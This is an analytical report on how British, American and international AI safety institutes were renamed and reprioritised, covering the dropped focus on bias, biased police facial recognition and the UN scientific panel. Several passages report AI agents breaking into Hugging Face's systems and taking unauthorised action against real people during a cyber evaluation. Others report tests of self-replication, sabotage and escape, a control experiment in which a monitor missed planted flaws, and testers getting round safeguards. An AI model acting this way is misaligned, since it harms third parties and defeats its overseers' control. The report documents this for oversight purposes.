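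The closest thing to insider testimony is about the delayed AI bill. In February 2025, according to Jackson, anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers were delaying the bill to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, said the committee had asked the science minister whether the bill's absence was a response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk. The government replied that it still intended to legislate. If the sources were right, concern about American reactions affected British AI policy in the month the institute was renamed. That makes it more plausible that the same concern affected the name, but the sources were not talking about the institute.

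### Did a new name protect the institutes?

A more sympathetic political explanation is that officials adopted the language of security so that a safety body could survive under a hostile government. If so, political pressure led them to change the label in order to protect the work.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, came close to this argument without quite making it. When Britain renamed its institute, he said that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on" (quoted in MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*). He later welcomed the US centre's focus on security vulnerabilities, and his group noted that NIST's work on advanced AI had begun under the first Trump administration. In early 2025, the think tank Brookings urged Trump to keep the US institute because it helped American innovation. Carson,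 his group and Brookings all defended the work as valuable to the new government, but none of them claimed that the word "security" had saved it.

The dates also count against the simplest version of this case, that the US institute changed its name to avoid being cut. Axios reported in May 2025 that the institute had already narrowly escaped major cuts while it was still the AI Safety Institute, before Lutnick announced its new purpose. The new name might have protected it from later threats, but showing that would require evidence from the people who chose it. The British institute faced no comparable threat of closure.

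### The international network

The institutes' international network also changed its vocabulary. Raimondo had planned the network, whose members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, which took the chair.

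The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) set four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting test results, and inclusion. Inclusion meant sharing information and tools with countries at every level of development, so that more of them could take part in the science of AI safety.

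In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, says the aim is to keep the science of measurement and evaluation in step with the technology, and to build the public trust that encourages people to adopt AI. It uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name and does not repeat the commitment to inclusion. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reports that a draft document described the change as a "re-focus".

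Neither the announcement nor the draft, as reported, names a country that pushed for the new name. The US is an obvious candidate, and a little circumstantial evidence supports this. That September the American and British governments signed a technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which gave their renamed institutes a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". It proposed that they work on measurement and standards, and linked evaluation to adoption, much as the network did three months later. But Britain also signed that agreement and then took over coordinating the network, so it may have wanted the change just as much. Other members may have preferred a name that kept the Americans involved.

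The US stayed in the network, at least formally. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argued in April 2026 that American withdrawal from joint testing had left the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". But when members met in Seoul later that year, they completed their first best-practice guidance, which was for outside organisations that test AI models. The AI Security Institute still listed the US as a member and described the guidance as building on an American document from NIST. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. Both an institute worried about catastrophe and a company that only wanted to know whether its product worked could use it.

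## The objection that present harms were dropped, and who took them up

The new priorities could be wrong whether evidence or politics set them. Critics say that the institutes and the international report turned away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, invasions of privacy and abuses of human rights. Researchers have documented these harms better than most of the dangers that governments now put first. They also fall on identifiable people, such as a man whom police arrest because of a faulty computer match, while the victims of an AI-assisted pandemic are still hypothetical.

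### What the UK government ruled out

On 14 February 2025 the UK government announced that its institute would focus on the most serious risks and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Bias had been part of the institute's remit since 2023.

Ten days after the 2025 announcement, Kyle, the technology secretary, worded the exclusion in two more ways. In a letter to the Commons committee, he announced that the institute would not focus on "issues such as" bias and free speech, which leaves room for other exclusions. In his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, he described the team's existing work, saying it "doesn't centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Neither version forbids the institute's researchers from measuring bias.

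It is odd to pair bias with freedom of speech, because "bias" can mean two things. One is a political slant in a chatbot's answers, and many people would rather a government laboratory did not judge that, just as they would rather it did not judge what others may say. The other is that a system makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, which a laboratory can measure without taking a political position. The exclusion covers both meanings, although Kyle's remark about "deciding what counts" fits the first much better.

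The government did not drop all present harms either. Kyle gave the institute a new team to study fraud and sexual abuse imagery, which have identifiable victims today. The harms he excluded were mostly those caused by people who use AI lawfully, or think they do, such as an employer screening job applicants or a police force looking for a burglar.

### Two different objections

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute made the best-known criticism. He was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut out "any attention to bias in AI applications", though the words "not focus" don't require such a strong reading. In the statement reproduced by Say, he warned of leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", and doubted that ministers still had a plan for them. He also wanted the government to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. In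 The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and thought that inaction could turn the public against AI.

Birtwistle called national security "an essential duty of any government" and complained that ministers had dropped something else they had promised to do. He did not say that bias matters more than biological weapons. Some critics of the new priorities would go further and put present harms first. They can argue that present harms are certain, while catastrophic ones may never happen, and that present harms often fall on people who are already disadvantaged.

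The usual reply is that severity can outweigh certainty. If an AI-assisted pandemic could kill millions, even a small chance of it might justify more effort than a large number of unfair hiring decisions. But nobody can estimate that chance well, so neither side can settle the matter by calculation. A second reply seems easier to assess because it concerns the institute's actual job. Harms that researchers have already documented thoroughly may need enforcement, and the institute is not a regulator. This reply works for known faults in familiar systems, but not for a new model whose biases nobody has yet measured.

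The other objection is that a security body cannot assess security well if it ignores other harms. It doesn't depend on any ranking of harms. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, comes closest to making it, although her statement never mentions bias. She welcomed signs that the UK institute might investigate the use of advanced AI in defence, but feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would give these systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She noted that adversaries can extract sensitive data from a model's training set, which breaches both privacy and security. On the day ministers announced a partnership with Anthropic, she also said she wanted evaluators "insulated from industry partnerships".

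Others made the point more loosely. MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation as saying that "we can't be secure when AI is unsafe". Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, told the Independent that security and transparency reinforce each other.

Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). A tester who tried a model's safeguards only in English would therefore overrate them, and an attacker could get around them by switching languages. Uneven performance across languages also harms ordinary users. The panel cites a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

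This overlap is only partial. A chemist can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent without knowing whether it marks down women's job applications. The second objection therefore gives a security institute good reason to study some kinds of unfairness and some privacy failures, but not to restore the whole 2023 list.

### A biased system in policing

British police use facial recognition to search the Police National Database. An officer starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera. An algorithm from the German company Cognitec compares it with about 19 million photographs of people in custody and returns possible matches. A trained operator looks at these and passes any apparent match to the investigator, who should find other evidence before acting. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary*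 (2025) of tests by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute.

The results depend on a threshold, which sets how similar two faces must be before the algorithm returns a match. A low threshold finds more real suspects and also more innocent people. The NPL measured the false positive identification rate, meaning how often the system returns somebody when the right person is not in the database. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) gives the rates at one of the lower settings:

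| Person in the picture | False positive identification rate | Expected wrong matches in 1,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | Fewer than 1 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99 |

The Home Office would not disclose which setting police were using, so the actual rates may have been lower. It accepted that the algorithm was more likely to return wrong matches for some groups, but only "in a limited set of circumstances". It also reported that when the right person was in the database, the system found them in over 99% of searches at the operational setting.

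Wilding and Boffey revealed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by raising the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. Those percentages don't separate correct matches lost from wrong ones avoided, so they can't show how much the higher threshold would have hindered crime-solving.

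In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that facial recognition software had confused him with another man of south Asian heritage, whom Choudhury thought looked ten years younger. Police held him for nearly ten hours. They had his photograph in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest, and they now have a second photograph of him.

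Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Publicly, the force denied that the arrest was unlawful and said that officers had relied on their own visual assessment. Either could be true, since even an unbiased algorithm sometimes picks the wrong person. But the human check that officials describe as the safeguard also failed in this case, and perhaps in others. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that inspectors found some investigators didn't know a match was intelligence, not evidence. The inspectors also found, in November 2026, that the algorithm still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often.

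Bias in a tool like this is also a security problem. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at the Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that wrong matches divert police resources as well as harming the people misidentified. Even an evaluator interested only in whether the system helped catch burglars would have to measure its errors for each group.

The case is a weaker argument about the UK institute's remit. The Cognitec algorithm does one narrow task, while the institute was set up to study the most capable general-purpose models, so it would probably never have tested this algorithm under either of its names. A government laboratory did test the algorithm and found the bias. The problems came after that test, when police chose the less fair setting and the public did not hear about it for more than a year.

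### The division of labour in Britain

Kyle left work on bias to his own department, which the government has since abolished. In any case, neither programme he named was a substitute for a laboratory that tests new models.

Policing has more specialised overseers, but dividing the work among them is not much use if the body that finds a fault doesn't tell the body that could act on it. One of these overseers is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said her office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite "regular engagement" with the Home Office and police bodies. Police chiefs had known about it for about 14 months.

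Oversight has become stronger since then. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) called on all forces to test routinely for bias. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO also audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. On 4 November 2026 the government promised an independent watchdog for police use of such technology, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). So other bodies are taking up the work for one well-publicised technology, though rather late. Their job is to supervise the police, which does not include examining general-purpose models before companies release them.

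### The UN panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025, is the best candidate to continue the broader agenda. Its 40 members come from all regions, including two from the United States and two from China, and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, so he leads both the narrower international report and the broader UN one.

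The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI divides its findings into seven domains:

- The state of AI science and where it is heading
- Uses in research, medicine, schools and farming
- Effects on the economy
- Security and the environment
- Human rights, democracy and the information people rely on
- Culture, personal autonomy and the safety of children
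- How to manage and govern AI, and how reliable it is

The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. It also found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that control of the technology is highly concentrated. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. The evidence on jobs is mixed. Employment of young American workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish researchers found almost no effect.

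The two chairs stressed different points at the launch, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio said that science cannot guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm, while Ressa said that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

On human rights, the panel warns that AI makes it possible to monitor whole populations, and that companies' demand for data threatens privacy at every stage of development. It notes that biased systems can discriminate illegally, often against women, children and racial minorities, and that people can't easily challenge a decision when nobody can explain how a system reached it. It suggests assessing a system's effect on human rights throughout its life. One assessment method draws on more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities.

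The environmental findings are less precise. The panel expects demand for energy, water and critical minerals to grow, emissions and electronic waste to increase, and poorer countries to bear a disproportionate share of the damage. It could not give a confident overall account because no standard way exists to measure and report these effects from mining to disposal.

The panel is most specific about children. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child abuse in 2025. The panel also worries about talking toys and companion chatbots. It recounts a mother's testimony to Congress about her 14-year-old son, whom a chatbot urged to "come home" shortly before he killed himself. The panel opposes banning minors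 from generative AI altogether, since a ban would also deny them educational and medical uses and would not protect adults.

The panel has at least as much formal standing as the international report, and it takes up again subjects such as bias, privacy and the environment, which Bengio's team no longer treats as separate risks. But it covers bias rather briefly. It mostly concerns general-purpose models, so a police force's matching algorithm is at the edge of its scope. Its mandate also excludes military AI, which Khlaaf wanted scrutinized more closely.

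In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI planned shorter briefs on pressing issues and named the environment and child safety among the likely topics. The first brief, announced in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was instead about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face's systems. This was a reasonable response to an alarming incident, but it suggests that urgent frontier risks can take attention away from slower harms even in a body with a broad mandate.

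The panel's independence is also in question. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed companies it assessed. A more important limitation is that the panel reviews evidence others have produced. It can cover what the international report left out, but it can't replace a government laboratory that tests models itself.

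### The Singapore Consensus

A second international document, also from July 2026, is closer to the institutes' new priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents a technical research agenda that grew out of a meeting in Singapore that May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. They designed it to complement the international report, and left out research on AI policy and on narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

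Casper and Mindermann's seven policy areas are cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and image-based abuse, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, models that anyone can download, and loss of control. Bias, privacy and the environment have no separate areas. They consider the science of preventing abuse imagery comparatively mature, but think the field lacks common standards, adoption, and safeguards that people cannot easily remove. For mental health, they want real-world trials and a cautious, gradual release, as with a new medicine.

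The agenda that frontier researchers set therefore now includes child safety and mental health, but not discrimination. One possible reason is that a chatbot encouraging suicide looks like a malfunction that engineers should fix, whereas unfair treatment often depends on who uses a system and for what, so it is harder to turn into a technical research problem.

### Subjects without a government evaluator

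Neither the British nor the American government appears to have asked any public body to test new general-purpose models for discriminatory outputs before their release. In Britain, the ICO can pursue unlawful uses of personal data, and the NPL can test a particular algorithm if someone commissions the test, but neither has the UK institute's early access to models. In the United States, Lutnick confined the centre's evaluations to national security, and the Trump administration has sought to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's voluntary risk guidance.

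Neither country has an obvious body to evaluate AI's environmental effects, and any such body would first have to develop the common measurements that the UN panel found lacking. Child safety is partly covered. The UK institute's criminal misuse team studies AI-generated abuse imagery, but no government laboratory in either country seems to be responsible for checking how a companion chatbot treats a distressed teenager before the company puts it on sale.

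## Whether the UK institute's work changed with its name

On the day he renamed the UK institute, Kyle promised that its work "won't change". Ten months later its director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". The two statements leave opposite impressions, though they don't strictly contradict each other, since an institute can get a new remit and keep doing the same work.

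The published record mostly supports Kyle about February 2025, since no visible programme stopped that month. It supports him less about the period that followed, when the institute set up a team to study crime, greatly expanded its research on keeping AI systems under control, and began tracking how AI spreads through society. Bias was the only subject to disappear, and the institute seems to have stopped publishing on it about a year before the renaming.

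Most of the evidence comes from the institute's research plans, grant schemes and blog. The blog lists about 25 posts from February 2024 until the renaming, and about 70 from then until late October 2026.

| Risk area | Published work before 14 February 2025 | Published work afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Tests of hacking skills, some with outside experts | More than 80 automated tests by May 2025; many results on named models in 2026 | Continued, then grew |
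| Chemical and biological | Question sets; comparisons with web search | Larger question sets, laboratory studies, research on safeguards; few details of methods | Continued and grew |
| Crime | Cybercrime among the 2023 priorities; no sign of a dedicated team | Team with the Home Office; work on fraud and child abuse imagery; few results | New team |
| Loss of control and alignment | Demonstrations by partners, tests of AI agents, early theoretical work | Tests of self-replication and sabotage; control and alignment teams; £27 million grant fund | Grew most |
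| Societal effects | A research director; a study of human-like AI; a grant scheme | Studies of persuasion, emotional dependence and adoption | Grew, with new topics |
| Bias | Tests of image generators and career advice, published February 2024 | Nothing in the research agenda's priorities, the blog's summaries or the main results report | Stopped, probably before the renaming |

### What the institute did in 2024

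In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) named four subjects for its tests of unreleased models: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. These look much like the four areas in the founding paper. But within misuse the institute had already picked out cyberattacks and chemical and biological capabilities, whereas DSIT's list three months earlier had also included large-scale disinformation. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was therefore roughly right to say in 2025 that it had focused on security from the start.

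The AI Safety Institute nevertheless reported two studies of bias in the same paper. In the first, its researchers repeated an academic experiment with newer image generators and found that the pictures had improved but the stereotypes remained. In the second, they invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model act as a friend and recommend a career to each one. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent. In the less affluent case, it usually suggested becoming a historian instead. The researchers chose career advice because a biased answer could plausibly affect what somebody earns.

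Critics of the renaming later feared losing this kind of test. But the researchers were already planning to move on to more realistic studies of how people use AI, with a particular focus on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs.

The next results the institute announced came from tests of publicly available models in April 2024, which covered cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomous behaviour and safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The tests did not cover bias or other societal impacts, though societal impacts were one of the four subjects the institute had named in February. That September it published research on a societal question unrelated to bias, whether people want AI to be more human-like.

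The mission statement also changed before the name did. The aim had been to minimise surprise, but by October 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described it as giving governments an empirical understanding of the "safety" of frontier systems. The present version replaces "safety" with "risks".

Grants were the other part of the institute's societal work. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* explains that the institute had so far concentrated on how models themselves could cause harm, and now wanted research on the systems and infrastructure around them. For example, a bank's trading software might be safe by itself but cause a crash when every other bank uses something similar. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that £8.5 million was earmarked for the scheme, including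 £4 million for a first phase of around 20 projects.

The scheme is a fair test of Kyle's promise, because the institute invited applications under its old name and had not announced the winners when he spoke. It announced all 20 in *Strengthening AI resilience* in April 2025, seven weeks after the renaming, so ministers did not cancel the scheme. But the blog has no announcement of a second phase in the following 18 months, and it isn't clear what happened to the remaining money.

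### Crime and the defence partnership

The criminal misuse team is the clearest addition. The institute's founders had listed "cyber-criminality" among their interests, but fraud and child abuse imagery were not in the 2024 plans. In May 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* listed criminal misuse as one of six priority domains, along with cyber misuse, dual-use science (mainly chemistry and biology), autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

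For the team's early tests, researchers and government partners wrote questions that asked for technical help with a crime, such as how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. They reworded and repeated the questions to make a large set, put them to various models, and had another model sort the answers into refusals, insubstantial answers and substantial ones. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that these tests used only text, asked each question in isolation and measured only compliance, or how willing a model is to help. They did not show whether the help was any good, or whether a fraudster could get the same advice from a search engine. The institute planned to compare people using AI with people using internet search, which would measure uplift, the extra ability that a criminal gains from the model.

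The AI Security Institute published its approach to AI-generated child abuse imagery in December 2025. In early 2026 it published a way to measure how much models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. These posts show that the team Kyle announced has produced research. But the institute's main report on its results does not include crime as one of its domains, so there is little evidence of how the danger of AI-enabled crime has changed since the team began.

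The institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory may predate its announcement. On 14 February the UK government announced that the institute "will" partner with the laboratory. Ten days later Kyle told the Commons committee that the two already "collaborate closely" on the dual-use scientific abilities of advanced AI. It seems more likely that ministers were publicising an existing relationship than that the work began in those ten days. The institute decided not to describe its dual-use science work in the 2025 agenda, so it is impossible to say what the partnership has added.

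### Control and alignment

The institute expanded its work on loss of control more than anything else. It would have had little reason to do so if it had turned wholly to national security in the usual sense of threats from hostile states and criminals.

In 2024 this work was largely tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and demonstrations by outside groups. In one demonstration, for the Bletchley summit, Redwood Research had one model write code and a weaker model check it for planted flaws. The checker missed them about half the time. The institute also started working on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.

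Less than a month after the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* listed developers losing control of highly intelligent systems as a main concern, alongside deliberate misuse. By May 2025 the institute was working on loss of control in three ways. One group of researchers tested whether models had the abilities and tendencies that would make them dangerous. The control team looked for monitoring and restrictions that would contain a model even if it were hostile. The alignment team studied how to build systems that would not attempt harm, starting with ways to guarantee honesty.

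The institute's largest grant programme has the same purpose. The Alignment Project began with £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences (Research Connect, *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*). In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects and total funding of £27 million. In a written answer to Parliament that March, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) confirmed the total and said that many experts take the possibility of losing control of AI seriously.

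By comparison, the institute's Challenge Fund had £5 million. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* presents that fund as serving national security. The comparison slightly overstates public funding for the alignment work, because other funders contributed to the £27 million and the total does not show how much came from British taxpayers. Even so, the difference is surprising for an institute that supposedly gave up safety for security. Part of the explanation may be that officials broadened the meaning of "security". The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes the goal as preventing AI systems from acting in ways that threaten "our collective security", which includes systems that nobody told to do harm.

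The blog shows the same growth, with at least a dozen posts since the renaming on sabotage, concealment, escape from test environments or the monitoring of AI agents. In 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way, and described the security changes the institute had made.

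### Cyber, chemistry and biology

Kyle's promise holds up best for the two subjects the institute had put first in 2024, where it did bigger and better versions of the same work. By May 2025 its researchers had more than 80 automated cyber tests, and used specialists to find out how much a skilled attacker could get from a model. In biology, they had earlier asked a series of models 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. They later built separate biology and chemistry sets of more than 280 questions each, compared the models with people who held PhDs, and checked some AI-written laboratory instructions in a real laboratory.

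The main results are in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which it published in December 2025 as its first public assessment of two years of testing. It had by then examined more than 30 systems. Some of the findings were:

- The best models completed 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from less than 9% in late 2023.
- People without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with people who used only the internet.
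- Success on simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from under 5% to over 60% in about two years.
- Testers could still get round every system's safeguards, but on one recent model it took an expert over seven hours, against ten minutes for a model released six months earlier.

All of these results come from controlled tests, and the AI Security Institute cautioned that they might not carry over to the real world. It also thought it might be underestimating what the models could do, because its testers did not always give the models the best tools or unlimited computing power.

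The institute's blog shows roughly when its cyber work became more prominent. After the renaming, it published no post in 2025 that was mainly about how well models can hack. Between late February and July 2026 it published about eight posts on AI and cyberattacks or cyber defence, including tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 done jointly with the US centre. If the new name had caused this increase, it should have come sooner. Rapid progress in the models seems a better explanation, although the dates show when the institute chose to publish, not when it ran the tests.

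### Societal effects without bias

The institute's societal research grew, although the new name alone would probably lead people to expect it to shrink. *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) announced that the institute had hired the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield to lead this research, and he stayed on as a research director. The 2025 agenda also introduced societal resilience as "a new research activity", with plans to track people's overreliance on AI, changes in the labour market, and the instability that could follow when many AI agents interact.

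Some of this work is very different from anything Kyle described in Munich. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. When an AI companion service stopped working one day in June, posts in an online community of its users rose to more than 30 times the normal rate. Many users described feeling anxious or losing sleep.

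The institute also ran a study of political persuasion with over 76,000 participants, published in *Science*. Larger models were more persuasive, and training a model to persuade had an even larger effect, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In another experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who used a search engine. In 2026 the institute studied flattery by chatbots, whether they identify themselves as AI when asked, and how much they raise productivity at work.

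The institute limits its work on societal effects to those closely tied to what models can do, and leaves out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". The productivity study, which it carried out with a new government unit on the future of work, suggests that it doesn't apply this limit very strictly.

Bias could easily have fallen inside that limit, since unequal career advice is a direct product of the model. The 2025 agenda includes a plan to study whether advice on health, relationships and careers improves or harms users' wellbeing. In 2024 the researchers had asked whether a model gives a richer child different advice from a poorer one. A model could leave every user slightly better off and still give those two children very different advice. The institute still compares groups of people in some of its work. It wanted to know, for example, whether some groups are easier to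 fool in a game where an AI system tries to deceive human players. So Kyle's exclusion does not seem to have ruled out studying demographic differences, but the researchers no longer set out to measure discrimination.

The exclusion was therefore less of a turning point than either Kyle's critics or his supporters assumed. The institute had published its only known bias tests a year earlier and appeared to have moved on to other work. In February 2025, ministers ruled out a return to bias testing.

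### Money and staff

In June 2023 the technology department had one AI researcher. The institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and over 30 that May, and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute says, on a page that predates its move to the Cabinet Office, that it now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million per financial year. It tested 16 models in its first year, according to Hersey (2024) in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, and had tested more than 30 in total by the end of 2025.

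HM Treasury promises the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but does not say over how many years. The same package includes £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The institute's budget will therefore understate public spending on biological risk.

None of the table's figures is broken down by subject, so they can't show how each team's share of the institute changed. When an institute triples in size, nearly every team can grow even if some get a smaller share of the total. The societal researchers may have gained colleagues but lost influence, or the reverse. Settling this would require internal budgets and staff lists.

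### Results the public doesn't see

In 2024 the institute planned to release only "a select portion" of its results and to keep its detailed methods confidential, so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that before the Trends Report, the institute had mainly shared results inside government and with AI companies. The Trends Report shows that safeguards vary widely, but it does not name the models or companies behind the results, so readers cannot tell whose safeguards are weak. The institute's 2026 posts on individual models are more informative, but nearly all concern cyber.

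The public also can't tell what a company did after receiving a warning. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a 2026 parliamentary exchange in which the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The institute's publications don't show whether it missed the problem, found it and was ignored, or never tested that version.

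Secrecy can explain why little has been published on chemical weapons, so the public record doesn't show how much of that work goes on. It is unlikely to explain the lack of results on career advice for teenagers. The institute published such results in 2024, when it had a quarter of its present staff, and it would probably have published more by now if it were still running similar tests.

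## How the US centre's work changed under three names

The US centre got its second name and a new remit in June 2025. When it was renamed again in autumn 2026, the remit stayed almost word for word the same. The bigger changes came between the two renamings, within a few months of 2026. The centre lost two directors and was reportedly ordered to stop publishing some of its results, while the White House built a separate, largely secret system for testing the most capable models.

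### The safety institute

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It and the UK institute then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development, and NIST still lists both among the centre's publications. The US institute also drafted guidelines to help developers manage the risks of their models, and revised the draft once.

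In its founding press release, the institute had promised work on the "known impacts" of AI, but its best-known tests were of dangerous capabilities. Lutnick's later focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks was therefore mostly a continuation of its existing testing.

### CAISI and the AI Action Plan

Lutnick's new remit for the centre changed its relationship with industry more than its list of risks. The U.S. Department of Commerce made the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research, a role that resembles the "front door" OpenAI had proposed three months earlier. Agreements with companies remained voluntary.

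The centre's main new task was to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. That phrase could well cover Chinese models that repeat their government's views. If so, the US centre may study one kind of political slant. British ministers had ruled out that subject for their own institute four months earlier.

Hendrix (2026) notes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* that the stated goal of US policy is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration gave the centre further tasks in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The centre was to collaborate with leading American developers. It and NIST were also to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on responding to AI failures, so that a faulty system would do as little damage as possible to critical services. Ten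 months later, Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still outlining that problem in *AI Incident Management*.

Under the plan, NIST was also to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organisations use to find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. The list did not include bias, though bias overlaps with diversity, equity and inclusion. This is one of the clearest cases of politics changing an official account of AI risk, since it is hard to think of a finding about AI that could have prompted it. The instruction had little bearing on the centre's tests, which had not covered those subjects.

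Much of the centre's other work under its second name was about measurement. In early 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance meant to make test results more valid and easier to reproduce. It also held three workshops on how organisations monitor AI after deploying it. NIST (2026) reported repeated calls at the workshops for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. According to NIST, the centre also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase. Little of this is national security work. It is typical of a standards agency, and it could help people worried about discrimination as much as those worried about cyberattacks.

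### Testing Chinese models

The centre's most detailed public reports under its second name are about Chinese models. It evaluated several models from the company DeepSeek in 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. A later report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), shows the centre's method most fully. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it.

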